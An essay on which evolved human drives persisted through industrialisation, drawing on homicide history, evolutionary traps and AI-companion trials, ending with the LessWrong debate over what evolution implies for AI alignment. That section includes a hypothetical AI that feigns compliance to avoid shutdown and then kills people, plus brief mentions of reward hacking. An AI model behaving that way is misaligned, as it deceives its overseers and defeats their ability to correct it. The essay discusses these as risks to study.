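| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

Most of the fall therefore came before industrialisation. Sweden's rate was down to 1.3 by 1754, when the country was still agricultural. Italy's rate, however, was about 18 in the early nineteenth century and fell steeply only after 1850.

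Historians disagree about how far to trust such figures. *Hard numbers* argues that theories built on them should take the figures' limits and historical context more seriously. However, correcting some of the known errors would make the fall larger. Perhaps only a tenth of early homicides in Amsterdam brought a suspect to court, so rates from early court records are probably too low. Better medicine now saves many wounded people, but it made little difference before the late nineteenth century. Errors in population estimates could easily distort a 50% difference, but hardly one of tenfold or more.

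The killings that became rare were mostly fights between men in public. Women made up 7% of victims before the seventeenth century and 27% in the eighteenth. Family members were usually fewer than a tenth of medieval victims, but more than half in England in the 1850s and 1860s. The sex and age pattern of violent offenders hardly changed, but their social class did, because medieval elites had been at least as violent as everyone else. Nobles were about 4% of fourteenth-century Venice's population but committed 22% of recorded assaults. In Amsterdam, wealthy churchgoers gave up violence after about 1620, while poorer men kept fighting with knives.

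A homicide rate can also fall without any change in values, because a country with fewer young men will usually have fewer killings, even if its young men are as quick to fight as their fathers were. *Unravelling the Homicide Drop* reports that the average European rate has fallen by 37% since the 1990s, with recent signs of a rise in Sweden and Denmark. *The contribution of age structure to the international homicide decline* found that homicide in several regions fell along with the share of people aged 15 to 29.

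### Drift, incentives and evolved flexibility

One reading of all these changes is that values drifted as people learned new wants from parents, preachers and books, and that these wants needn't have served whatever the old ones evolved for. The order of events gives this reading some support. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* found that secular and cosmopolitan values predicted later economic growth, while growth didn't predict later values. If that is right, prosperity can't be the main cause of the changes. But Welzel, using data from 49 countries, found that wealth and values each predicted the other.

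Another reading is that the drives stayed the same and the incentives changed. A father who wants his son to do well will teach obedience if the boy is going to work for a harsh landlord, and independence if employers pay for initiative. *The crisis we are not naming* similarly attributes individualism to private ownership, competition and the profit motive rather than to modernisation itself.

On the third reading, the drives themselves can adjust to circumstances. Selection may have favoured people whose priorities shifted with their surroundings, because someone likely to die young gains little by saving for old age. *Psychological origins of the Industrial Revolution* (Baumard, 2018) applies this idea to eighteenth-century England, which Baumard argues was richer than any earlier society. In his account, affluence made the English more patient, optimistic and trusting and less materialistic,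 and these traits made them more inventive. If this reading is right, a forager band that enjoyed generations of safety and plenty should have changed in the same direction.

On the incentives reading, people's priorities are fixed, and they behave differently in a safe town because different behaviour is rewarded there. If priorities are instead flexible, living in safety changes what people want, and they may still want those things after moving somewhere dangerous.

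Baumard's critics doubt that the historical evidence can support his theory. Haushofer (2019) objects in *Psychological origins of the industrial revolution* that the theory lacks causal evidence and adequate psychological measurements. Stephenson (2019) argues in *Timing is everything* that its indicators of wealth are increasingly fragile. Baumard accepted that the theory needs better data on living standards, preferences and innovation.

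Researchers have also used affluence to explain the Scientific Revolution, in *Quantifying the scientific revolution*, and the spread of moralising religions more than two thousand years ago. *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* tested the explanation for religion on 592 people in eight societies and found no reliable link between material security and how moralistic their gods were. An explanation applied to religion, science and industrialisation may be powerful, or it may be too vague to disprove.

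There is better causal evidence that money can change character. In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina opened a casino and began paying every adult member a share of the profits, averaging about $4,000 a year. Randall Akee and colleagues found that children in families that received the money became more conscientious and agreeable. This supports one step in the flexibility reading, though the change may have come from calmer parents rather than from an evolved response to plenty.

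### A stabbing in Zurich

In late fourteenth-century Zurich, the butcher Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher to death for calling his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter". Oechen paid a fine to the dead man's family and lived a respectable life afterwards. Between about 1480 and 1530, after long legal and political disputes, the city stopped accepting the defence of honour as an excuse.

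On the incentives reading, a man like Oechen had something to protect. Suppose that ignoring an insult would lose him *L*, because people who think him weak will cheat him, that courts would recover a share *s* of this, and that fighting costs him *F* in risk and fines. He should fight if

(1 − *s*)*L* > *F*.

Suppose a man would lose 10 by ignoring an insult and 4 by fighting. Where there are no courts, he fights. If courts recover 80% of his losses, he loses only 2 by ignoring the insult, so he should not fight, even though he wants the same things as before. Thrasher and Handfield (2017) add in *Honor and Violence* that feuds and duels can persist after they stop providing useful information. A gentleman of 1800 had courts to protect his property, but if he alone refused to duel, people would call him a coward.

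Eisner gives reasons to doubt that courts and police explain the whole decline in homicide. Homicide rates stayed high in Italian cities despite their large police forces, and fell in the Low Countries without a strong central state. In Sweden they fell from about 1620 with no matching growth in state intervention, while the Lutheran church was preaching about sin and concern for the weak. This evidence favours drift, in the sense that people learned to understand insults differently. Eisner warns that most such explanations are "post hoc", fitted to the trend after historians had found it.

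On the flexibility reading, men who grew up with enough food and little danger became more trusting and less easily provoked. Two cases don't fit this explanation well. Seventeenth-century Sweden was poor, and the nobles of Venice were violent even though they were as rich as anyone in Europe. A defender could answer that the nobles were rich but not safe.

Moving people between safe and lawless places at different ages would separate the three explanations. If incentives explain honour violence, adults from a peaceful town should start answering insults with force soon after they arrive somewhere without courts. If flexibility explains it, those adults should change less than children who grow up there, and the children should become quick to take offence whatever their parents teach them. If drift explains it, people with equally safe childhoods and the same courts should still differ according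 to what they learned about honour.

In 1996 Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues had a stranger bump into male students at the University of Michigan and swear at them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in students from the American South, where the tradition of honour is stronger, and by 33% in northerners. All the students now lived under the same police and courts, so current incentives don't explain the difference. The samples were small, however. The economist Pauline Grosjean later found that American counties settled by Scots and Scots-Irish herders still have more homicides, but only in the South, where legal institutions had been weak. These findings suggest that people learn a code of honour from their elders, and that it survives longest where it is useful. There is less evidence here that such values are flexible.

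Whichever reading is right, a lawyer in modern Zurich still minds if a colleague insults her family in public. Like Oechen, she wants respect, but she does not want to use a knife to restore it.

### Choosing the drives before looking at the results

Whether this counts as a lasting drive or a lost value depends on how broadly one describes it, as is true of almost any drive. The broad desire for respect has survived, but the narrower desire to avenge an insult with bloodshed mostly hasn't, at least in Europe.

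The choice of drives raises a similar problem, since people today may call a drive fundamental partly because they still recognise it in themselves. That would make it unsurprising that the fundamental drives have lasted. Parental love and status are on most modern lists of fundamental motives, but blood revenge usually isn't. Yet when the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson searched accounts of 60 societies in the 1980s, they found blood feuds, capital punishment or an expressed desire for blood revenge in 57 of them. A scholar in medieval Zurich would surely have thought the wish to avenge a murdered brother as basic as the wish to feed a child.

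Surveys can be biased towards values that vary. Political scientists designed the World Values Survey largely to study changing values, and a question that everyone answers alike isn't much use to them. Jackson and Medvedev concede that their 40 questions don't cover all values and that a different set might give different results.

A fair test of which motives survived industrialisation would start with a fixed list. Readers who didn't know the study's purpose could go through early accounts of several dozen foraging societies and record whatever people repeatedly gave up food, time or safety for. The list would include every motive that appeared in, say, 80% of the societies, even the embarrassing ones, and describe each no more broadly than the ethnographer did. The researchers would then define what would count as survival of the motive and of the behaviour before looking at modern budgets,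 time diaries and crime records. The result would be a proportion, such as 14 motives out of 20, instead of a collection of examples.

Caring for children would very likely pass. Sharing meat with the whole camp might pass or fail depending on whether taxes count as sharing, which is a good reason to decide that beforehand. Protecting oneself against sorcery, which many foragers took very seriously, would probably fail in Sweden.

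The list would still have flaws. Ethnographers wrote down what interested them, and recent foragers are an imperfect guide to the ancestral environment because they often lived on poor land next to farmers and traders. The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled a rough version of the list in *Human Universals* (1991), though without this question in mind. Modern city dwellers would recognise plenty of its entries, such as gossip and a concern for what others think, but it also includes magic to win love and attempts to control the weather.

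## Features of the drives that carried over to modern conditions

Hunger and parental love have both survived industrialisation, but parents are glad to love their children, while millions of people take drugs to eat less. Biologists have a theory of how animals' old responses go wrong in landscapes that people have altered, and it helps to explain this difference.

### Evolutionary traps

Animals can't directly measure how good a nest site or mate will be, so they go by cues that used to accompany good results. In an *evolutionary trap*, a sudden change in the environment breaks the link between cue and result, and the animal's normal response lowers its survival or reproduction. The term comes from *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002), which warns that a trap can wipe out a population if its numbers fall too low before it adapts.

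Suppose that responding to a cue gains an animal 1 unit of fitness when the cue is right and loses it 2 when the cue is wrong, and that ignoring the cue makes no difference. If the cue is right a fraction *p* of the time, each response is worth on average

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2.

Suppose an animal gains 1 when it responds to a correct cue and loses 2 when it responds to a wrong one. Responding to a cue that is right 90% of the time yields an average of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, while responding to one that is right 40% of the time yields 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. The animal does better to ignore any cue that is right less than two-thirds of the time.

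Male giant jewel beetles in Australia look for mates that are large, reddish-brown and bumpy. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) describes how males mobbed discarded beer bottles, which were short and brown with bumps around the base, and ignored fertile females nearby. The manufacturer later removed the bumps, and the males went back to the females.

If a roadside had 20 big, brown, bumpy objects and 18 were female beetles, a male that responded to all of them would be right 90% of the time. If drivers then threw out 25 bottles that also fit this description, he would be right 18 times in 45, or 40% of the time, even though neither his eyesight nor the females had changed. The real situation was worse, because the males preferred the bottles.

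A response can also be wrong most of the time and still be worth having. Cockroaches run when they feel a gust of air like the one a striking toad makes. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, gives the example of a cockroach that notices 90% of attacks and runs on 5% of the occasions when there is no toad. If toads are present only 1% of the time, about 84% of its dashes are false alarms. Running is still worthwhile if the benefit of escaping a toad is more than about five and a half times the harm of a false alarm. Parents are in a similar position when they hear a baby cry at night, since missing a real illness is far worse than getting up unnecessarily.

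In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, Robertson and Hutto (2006) explain that a habitat can become a trap when the cue that attracts animals to it gets stronger, when the habitat itself gets worse, or when both happen. The trap is called an equal-preference trap if animals fail to tell the bad habitat from the good one, and a severe trap if they prefer the bad one. To prove that either kind exists, a researcher has to measure what the animals prefer and show that the choice leaves them worse off. In 2006, only a few studies had done both.

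Robertson, Rehage and Sih surveyed 445 studies for *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (2013) and found that 86% of severe traps combined danger with heightened attraction, according to Zimmer's *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps* (2013). They also predicted that a trap will work better the more it resembles a cue that was reliable in the past, so a response that served an animal well for a million years may be especially easy to exploit. We can't tell from this work how often old responses fail, because researchers look for traps and publish fewer papers about animals that cope well with changes such as a new road.

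Animals don't always learn from experience to escape an evolutionary trap. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) gives the example of a frog that lays its eggs in a pond and leaves, so it never finds out that the pond dried up. Gannets that follow fishing boats get a meal of discarded fish each time, so they have little reason to stop, even though the fish is poor food for their chicks. Similarly, someone who lives on biscuits enjoys them now but may not develop diabetes for twenty years. People usually find out about a social mistake, such as insulting a host, much sooner, often the same evening.

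### Seven drives compared

Biologists count an animal as trapped when its preference lowers its fitness. By that standard, parents who stop at two children could be trapped by their devotion to those children. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to people and considers well-being as well as fitness, partly because people can think about their goals and choose among them. Including well-being makes the approach better suited to judging which drives people still have reason to welcome.

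The table below scores seven drives on six features that might keep a drive working in a new environment. A 2 means the feature clearly holds, a 1 that it partly holds and a 0 that it hardly holds. The first column covers whether the drive's cues still mark its real object, the thing they used to accompany, such as a child, a partner or nourishing food. The second covers whether people learn the object as a particular individual or recognise it by a fixed signal that anyone or anything could give off.

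| Drive | Cue still fits | Particular person | Hard to imitate | Others respond | Institutions help | People endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental care | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Favouring kin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Status | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fairness | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Empathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Appetite for food | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sexual desire | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

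Parents still come to love the particular baby they look after, and no other child can take its place. A neglected toddler screams, grandparents and teachers notice neglect, schools and family law support parents, and hardly any parent wants to love their child less. The only weakness of parental care here is that pets and apps can trigger part of the response.

Growing up together is still a good sign that two people are siblings, and no product can pass for a sibling someone grew up with. Inheritance law favours relatives, while rules against nepotism limit favouritism towards them, and people's opinions are similarly divided.

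Status is a weaker example because people can buy signs of it, such as followers and luxury cards. But colleagues soon correct someone who claims too much rank, and schools, firms and armies all give people status. Few people are proud of wanting it.

A broken promise or a stingy share still usually means somebody is taking advantage, and courts and contracts help the victim respond. The reaction also depends on who offers the bad deal. In a 2003 experiment by Alan Sanfey and colleagues, people playing the ultimatum game refused low offers from a human more often than the same offers from a computer. Fairness scores only 1 for being hard to imitate, because a news channel can make viewers furious about a benefit cheat they will never meet or one who doesn't exist.

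Empathy scores 0 on this feature because a film can make an audience weep over someone who never lived. A real photograph can also be a poor guide to where help is needed most, and villagers in another country can't easily tell a donor that the well he paid for is dry.

Sweetness still indicates energy in most foods, but it no longer indicates the vitamins and fibre that came with fruit, and most people today already have energy to spare. Artificial sweeteners also imitate the taste very cheaply. Sexual desire scores a little higher than the taste for sweetness because it often settles on one partner, who, unlike food, has wishes of their own, but a free image can also arouse it.

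The features may explain why acting on some drives still tends to bring people the benefits the cues once indicated, while acting on others often brings something worse. They can't explain why some motives lasted and others vanished, because all seven drives have survived as motives, including those with the lowest scores.

### Ice cream and friendship

Steven Byrnes suggests in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that new technology tends to satisfy human drives more directly than what came before, as ice cream does for taste and video games do for the drive to explore. He compares this to reward hacking in AI, where a system scores well without doing the task the score was meant to measure. But he thinks technology has so far been much less successful at satisfying the social instincts behind friendship, love and the wish to be respected. Puppies and social media satisfy them a little, but people's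 deepest values still centre on other living people.

He is probably right about the general pattern, and the table suggests a reason for it. A factory can make the molecule that a taste bud responds to, but a woman who wants her mother's approval would notice if it came from someone else. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose work Autzen discusses, draws a related distinction between animals that rely on a single signal, like the cockroach, and those that combine several. Reed warblers judge whether an egg belongs in their nest by its size, when it appeared and whether they have seen a cuckoo nearby, so a cuckoo has to get more than one thing right. This protection is partial, because the same warblers will feed a cuckoo chick once it has hatched and started calling.

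Byrnes's contrast has exceptions on both sides. People in Kevin Hall's feeding trial overate processed meals that they liked no better than the unprocessed ones, so modern food can do harm without tasting better. Some crude substitutes also act on the social instincts. In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow took infant monkeys from their mothers and gave them cloth-covered dummies. The infants clung to these for most of the day, even when a bare wire dummy supplied the milk. In 1978 Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported that very small doses of morphine reduced the cries of puppies separated from their companions.

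Harlow's monkeys grew up badly disturbed. They could hold the cloth mother when they were frightened, but they couldn't learn from it how to behave with other monkeys. An imitation can therefore satisfy part of a social drive very well and leave out something the animal needs just as much.

### AI companions as a test

Byrnes worries that virtual friends, especially once they have expressive faces and voices, could make the social instincts as easy to satisfy with a manufactured substitute as taste already is. Friendship, love and status seeking would then have to compete with a product, as fruit competes with sweets.

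AI can already produce the words of sympathy. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people chose whether a sympathetic message would come from a human or an AI. In the first, 152 adults imagined painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". They significantly preferred the human deck, but when they did choose the AI, they rated its replies as better and said the replies made them feel more heard.

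So people wanted something from the human other than a well-written message. They may have wanted to know that somebody had made an effort for them, or they may have expected a machine to be bad at empathy. Familiarity would correct that expectation, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* suggests that attitudes to machine empathy can improve with time.

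The most detailed evidence on effects over several weeks comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity associated with seeking a relationship. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

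People preferred a moderately warm AI model to the warmest one. If companionship worked like sugar, they should have preferred the warmest. The novelty also wore off. In the first conversation, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. The warmer models also left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to have an AI companion in future. Users felt less understood over the weeks, and the month of conversation did not detectably improve their mental or social health.

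Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting that grows while liking fades, a pattern researchers also see in addiction. It is closer to a craving than to a deepening friendship, but the changes were modest, most of them a few points out of 100, and calling these people addicted would be an exaggeration.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes the texting experiment with first-year students, which also included a group who wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. Over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in both the chatbot and diary groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The students with human partners were the most likely to continue after the study ended. De Freitas objects that those students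 had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that the bot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

His own evidence points to a weakness in the idea that attachment to particular individuals protects the social drives. Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, and only the death of a beloved pet ranked higher. When the company removed an erotic role-play feature, many users wrote as if someone they knew had gone. These users had become attached to one particular companion, much as adoptive parents become attached to one particular child, even though the companion was a product.

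AI companions will probably narrow the difference that Byrnes describes without removing it. They can already supply attention, sympathy and the feeling of being needed, and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that some users have begun to replace intimate relationships with them. They are much less able to supply respect that other people will recognise, a share of the family's work or an honest complaint. A companion that always approves of its user also removes the correction that regulates other social drives. But both trials used text-only systems much weaker than today's best models, and neither lasted more than a month, so they can't show how a companion with a face, a voice and ten years of shared memories would affect its user.

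### Ranking the features

The six features differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them. From best supported to worst, they are:

1. The cue still fits. Trap theory predicts that this should matter, and the jewel beetles' return to the females after the bottles changed is good evidence that it does. Pets are an exception, since a spaniel sets off parental feelings without being a child, and its owners are usually delighted.

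2. The object is a particular person. The attachment of adoptive families and of kibbutz parents is the main evidence for this. But the dislike of being cheated is robust too, and it works on strangers. Mourning for a chatbot is an exception of the opposite kind.

3. Other people respond and correct. Their reactions come quickly enough to learn from, which a damaged pancreas doesn't. The trouble is that people correct one another towards whatever their group rewards. Neighbours' opinions kept men fighting over insults in medieval Zurich, and they help to keep Korean parents paying for lessons late into the evening.

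4. Imitation is expensive. Cheap imitation goes with the familiar problems of snacks and slot machines. Sexual images, however, are now almost free, and most people still want a partner.

5. People endorse the drive. This has made little difference for most of history, because nobody could do much about a drive they disliked. People who despise status seeking still mind being overlooked. Appetite suppressants have begun to change that, and endorsement could move up the list as more such drugs appear.

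6. Institutions support it. Parental attachment outlasted institutions that worked against it in the kibbutzim, and nepotism has outlasted centuries of rules. Institutions seem to affect behaviour more than motives.

Blood revenge doesn't fit this order well. A man who wanted to avenge his brother had a particular enemy in mind, and his neighbours reacted strongly to what he did, so revenge would score well on the second and third features. Yet it largely disappeared from European cities, where courts stopped excusing it and people came to disapprove of it. This suggests that the last two features should rank higher, at least for behaviour.

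The ranking rests on very little evidence. Suppose four of the seven drives count as working well today and three as often going wrong. There are 35 ways to pick three drives out of seven, so a meaningless feature that singled out three at random would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching the failures exactly. With six such features, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (34/35)⁶, or about 16%. The chance would be much higher if the features could be reworded until they fit.

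The scores were also assigned after the outcomes were known, and they depend on how one describes each drive's object. If hunger were described simply as a desire for delicious food, a doughnut would count as fully satisfying it.

The features are also not independent. If a drive is directed at a particular person, that person can usually respond and is hard to imitate, so the second, third and fourth features may be little more than three descriptions of the same fact. Separating them requires unusual cases that have some of these features but not others. AI companions are useful here because they can be particular individuals to their users and can respond, but are very easy to copy.

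### Predictions that could fail

A better test of the features is to predict what will happen to these drives next.

If attachment to particular people protects friendship, a good AI companion should have little effect on the social lives of people who already have close friends. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of a large group a companion with a face, a voice and a long memory, and following everyone for two years. The prediction fails if the companion causes people who had close friends at the start to spend at least a fifth less time with those friends. Byrnes's worry would then look well founded.

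Status seeking should depend on who people think is watching. As automated accounts multiply, users should care less about their total number of followers and more about how many they believe are human. The prediction is wrong if users keep pursuing the total as hard as before.

Empathy has a low score for resisting imitation, so it should be one of the easiest social drives to exploit. Once realistic pictures of invented victims are free to make, fake charity appeals should deceive more people than fake messages from a daughter whose parents can call her to check. Donors may learn to rely on charities they trust rather than on what they see. If donors can spot invented victims unaided as easily as parents can expose an impostor, the score is wrong.

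De Freitas makes two predictions about the drive to give care. First, increasing users' attachment to an AI companion should make its guilt-inducing messages more effective when they try to leave. Second, users who feel responsible for an AI should withdraw more from other people, even after controlling for the comfort it gives them. If withdrawal depends only on comfort, companion apps compete mainly with friends who listen, and hardly at all with the people and animals who need care.

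The hardest test for endorsement would be a safe pill that weakened parental love as reliably as semaglutide weakens hunger. A tired parent with a demanding job might have practical reasons to take it. If endorsement matters, very few parents would take it, even on the worst nights, though many people might take a pill that helped them get over a former partner.

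## Whether robust drives count against the drift claim

Parents' love for their children has survived contraception and the kibbutz children's houses, and parents who turned down a pill to weaken that love would be protecting it. Writers on AI disagree about whether its survival counts against the drift claim, largely because they mean different things when they say that something has stayed the same. They may mean people's genetic success, the care for offspring that selection favoured, or the benefit of that care to the child.

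### Genetic success

Soares sees no conflict between loving one's children and failing to pursue fitness. He asks parents to imagine their children moving from flesh to silicon and leaving their genomes behind. Few would feel that losing the DNA meant losing almost everything they valued about the children. He also imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that better serves the same purposes, such as finding safe places with plenty of food, and to adjust you so that you stay just as attractive to partners. A person who wanted only fitness would accept at once.

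*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that arguments like the one about silicon children use the wrong meaning of "gene". Selection favours inherited traits, whatever material carries them. DNA takes few resources to make, so if selection favoured having more DNA molecules, animals would fill their cells with spare copies, and they don't. A mother who hopes her daughter will inherit the family stubbornness therefore wants something close to genetic success. The correction is fair, but adoptive parents love children who inherit none of their traits.

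People's behaviour is a clearer test than imaginary offers. Byrnes notes that if men wanted as many descendants as possible, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. Sperm banks instead have to look for donors, and many pay them.

In Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist, Doomimir, argues that parental love has become less closely tied to genetic fitness since industrialisation, because parents now have more ways to help their children that do nothing for the family's genes. He says the link would break altogether if people could one day copy their minds into computers. Doomimir doesn't simply speak for Davis, and his opponent, Simplicia, has good replies. She thinks aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies, and Doomimir agrees that sane aliens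 could have.

The Swedish family records, in which small families rose socially but left fewer descendants, support Doomimir's account of the history.

Soares distinguishes his claims about people from a more contentious claim about AI. He thinks an AI whose aims reflected human good only as loosely as human aims reflect fitness would create a future with little good in it. Someone can accept the claims about people and still doubt this one.

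### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, replies that Soares criticises a detail of the design and ignores the outcome, which Cannell measures by the number of copies of a species' genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1 on this measure, he says, humans score more than 10,000. That figure is roughly right, since there are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop breeding, we might expect to find ruins left by clever dinosaurs or elephants. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because we know of only one species that has built a city.

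Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, argued in 2024 for an even broader idea of success. Selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist and keep existing, including tools and ideas as well as animals. Grace thinks humans are doing surprisingly well by that standard, because they may well last a very long time and spread to other stars.

Both answers confuse the survival of a species with the fitness of individuals. In a comment on Cannell's essay, the pseudonymous critic TekhneMakre describes a gene that slightly helps whoever carries it and slightly harms everyone. Suppose a fraction *f* of the population carries such a gene. People without it leave

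1 − 0.3*f*

offspring each, people with it leave 10% more, and an average of 1 keeps the population steady. When one person in ten has the gene, carriers leave 1.07 offspring and everyone else leaves 0.97, so the gene spreads. Carriers always do better than their neighbours, so eventually everyone is a carrier. By then each person leaves only 0.77 offspring, and the population shrinks by nearly a quarter every generation. Selection has worked normally throughout. The size of a population is therefore a poor guide to how well its members do what selection rewards.

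Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell points out that in many species only a small fraction of individuals ever breed, so a species can succeed while most of its members fail. He also mentions men who have gone to great lengths, in some cases committing crimes, to father children by donating sperm. TekhneMakre answers that what matters is whether people would have had more children if they had tried. Unlike a stag that loses every fight, a couple who could easily raise four children but stop at one are not trying to have as many as they can.

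TekhneMakre also argues that humans became numerous because technology made them powerful, and power is useful for almost any purpose. To learn what people want, we should look at what they do when they can choose freely, and they have mostly chosen to have smaller families.

The debate changed TekhneMakre's mind, though not in Cannell's favour. TekhneMakre came to think that evolution has no goal, because it can't plan, so it makes little sense to say that humans have either stuck to its goal or departed from it.

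Cannell's figures count against one version of the drift claim, in which a species that becomes powerful soon wipes out its own genes. Humans multiplied without needing to want fitness. But much of that growth came from fewer children dying while birth rates were still high, and birth rates have since fallen.

### The trait that selection favoured

Sotala thinks it was a mistake to treat fitness as the target in the first place. Suppose someone breeds moths and likes pale ones. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale wings, 48 have one copy and 16 have none, so 60% of the variants are pale. The breeder keeps every moth with two copies, three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none, which leaves 36, 36 and 8. Pale variants now make up

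(72 + 36)/160 = 67.5%.

If each remaining moth passes on 100 copies, the average number of copies left by each variant in the original population is its fitness, which is 45 for pale and 32.5 for dark. The breeder was selecting for paleness rather than fitness, so these numbers only measure how strongly he favoured pale moths.

Birds have a similar effect in the wild. They caught more of the pale moths in English cities blackened by soot, and more of the dark ones once the air was cleaner. Selection favoured opposite colours at different times, so Sotala concludes that selection has no single, lasting target.

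On this view, the question is whether people still have the particular concerns that selection favoured. Selection favoured people who cared for their children, and most parents still do, at great expense. People who choose not to have children are usually acting on other desires that selection also favoured. Sotala is cautious about analogies with AI, but he thinks training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting people to care for their children than like selecting them for fitness. If he is right, human history is weak evidence that an AI's values would persist as it became more capable.

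The commenter leogao accepts most of these facts but doesn't find them reassuring. Moth colours changed because of what kept moths alive, so survival and reproduction are better candidates for the target than any colour. The worry was always that the same drive would have different results in new surroundings, not that a new drive would appear. In leogao's example, an AI has always wanted to make tiny metal squiggles, though its makers think it wants something else. It pleases people only because they would otherwise switch it off. Once they can't, it kills them and makes squiggles, with no change in what it wants.

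Sotala replied by separating two claims that he thinks people often conflate. The *weak claim* is that when the context changes, behaviour may diverge from its original purpose by an unknown amount. The *strong claim* is that human history gives us good reason to expect behaviour to diverge so far that the purpose becomes unrecognisable. Sotala accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one. Leogao thinks the weak claim is the whole argument and is enough to make a sudden, dangerous change in an AI's behaviour a serious possibility.

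Leogao and Sotala also disagree about how strange modern behaviour is. The drive to breathe leaves little room for choice, but drives such as curiosity and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. For nearly all of history nobody could get rid of a disease, and then laboratories and international campaigns eradicated smallpox within a few generations. Leogao says an outside observer might think humans had suddenly acquired a new drive. Sotala answers that people in the distant past would easily have followed a story about sorcerers who destroyed a disease for ever, although they might have wondered why the sorcerers bothered to cure other tribes.

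Sotala concedes that a warrior who admired killing and enslaving his neighbours would find modern office life repulsive. But he thinks we can still understand what the warrior wanted, and that the warrior might come to accept office life if he found other ways to win love and respect. Perhaps so, but understanding someone's motives doesn't make that person safe, since the neighbours the warrior enslaved probably understood his motives too.

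Sotala's case also depends on how one describes the trait. Caring for offspring has carried over well, but selection would presumably also have favoured a readiness to have another baby whenever there is enough food to raise it, and that readiness has not carried over.

### The good of the child

If a two-year-old boy has an accident that leaves him unable to have children, his mother gains very little genetically by raising him. Genetically, she would do better to put the effort into another baby, but most mothers would be appalled by the idea. Her love now does little to spread her genes, yet she still feeds him, comforts him and sends him to school.

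Some people who discuss AI think the boy's interests are the right measure of success. They think an AI should be judged by whether it looks after people weaker than itself, regardless of whether it is loyal to the process that trained it. A parent with a baby is the most familiar example of a capable mind caring for a helpless one.

By this measure, parental love has adapted very well to modern life. Parents now take their children to be vaccinated and help them with fractions, which no forager did. They do so because they want their children to do well, so they can act on new knowledge about what helps children. Learning about nutrition doesn't improve a person's taste for sugar in the same way.

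But parents' care is often conditional, as it was for the Brazilian mothers Scheper-Hughes described and for forager parents who gave up newborns they couldn't carry. The Brazilian mothers changed once life was safer, but babies had already died by then. An AI whose care for people was similarly conditional might be devoted to them while resources were plentiful and abandon them when it had to choose.

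Care can also do harm when it responds to the wrong thing. People who love pugs keep up the demand for babyish faces that leave many of the dogs struggling to breathe. Parents can also be wrong about what is good for a child. A South Korean teenager's parents may be devoted to her and still keep her in a cram school until midnight when she would rather be in bed.

Training this kind of care into an AI would raise another problem. Parents want many things besides their children's good, and we call the result a success by picking out the part we admire. An AI trained to look after a simulated child might come to care about the child, or it might learn to exploit faults in the simulation that raise its score. Love seems simple to learn because people already have it. The human case is good evidence that concern for a weaker being can survive an enormous change in surroundings, but it doesn't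 give programmers a method for creating that concern.

### A designer who returns after 100,000 years

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes looks for a better comparison than natural selection and imagines a designer called Ev, whose job is more like a programmer's. About 100,000 years ago, Ev sets out to make humans who will spread their genes as well as possible. She can't make them want that directly, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of built-in drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food when they are hungry. She tries out some groups in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves.

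When Ev comes back in 2025, the drives all still work. People avoid pain, enjoy sweet things and want sex, but she could never have predicted how they live. Some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky or which tattoos they have. Others dislike parts of her design and have changed them, taking Ozempic for hunger, Adderall for attention and hormones to prevent pregnancy. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore the land around them, and they use it to explore imaginary landscapes in video games.

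Other animals sometimes surprise Ev too, usually because the climate has changed or a new species has arrived. But humans changed their own surroundings. Each invention gave them choices that Ev had never tested, and they used some of those choices to invent more. Byrnes expects the same of any AI that can learn and invent without human help.

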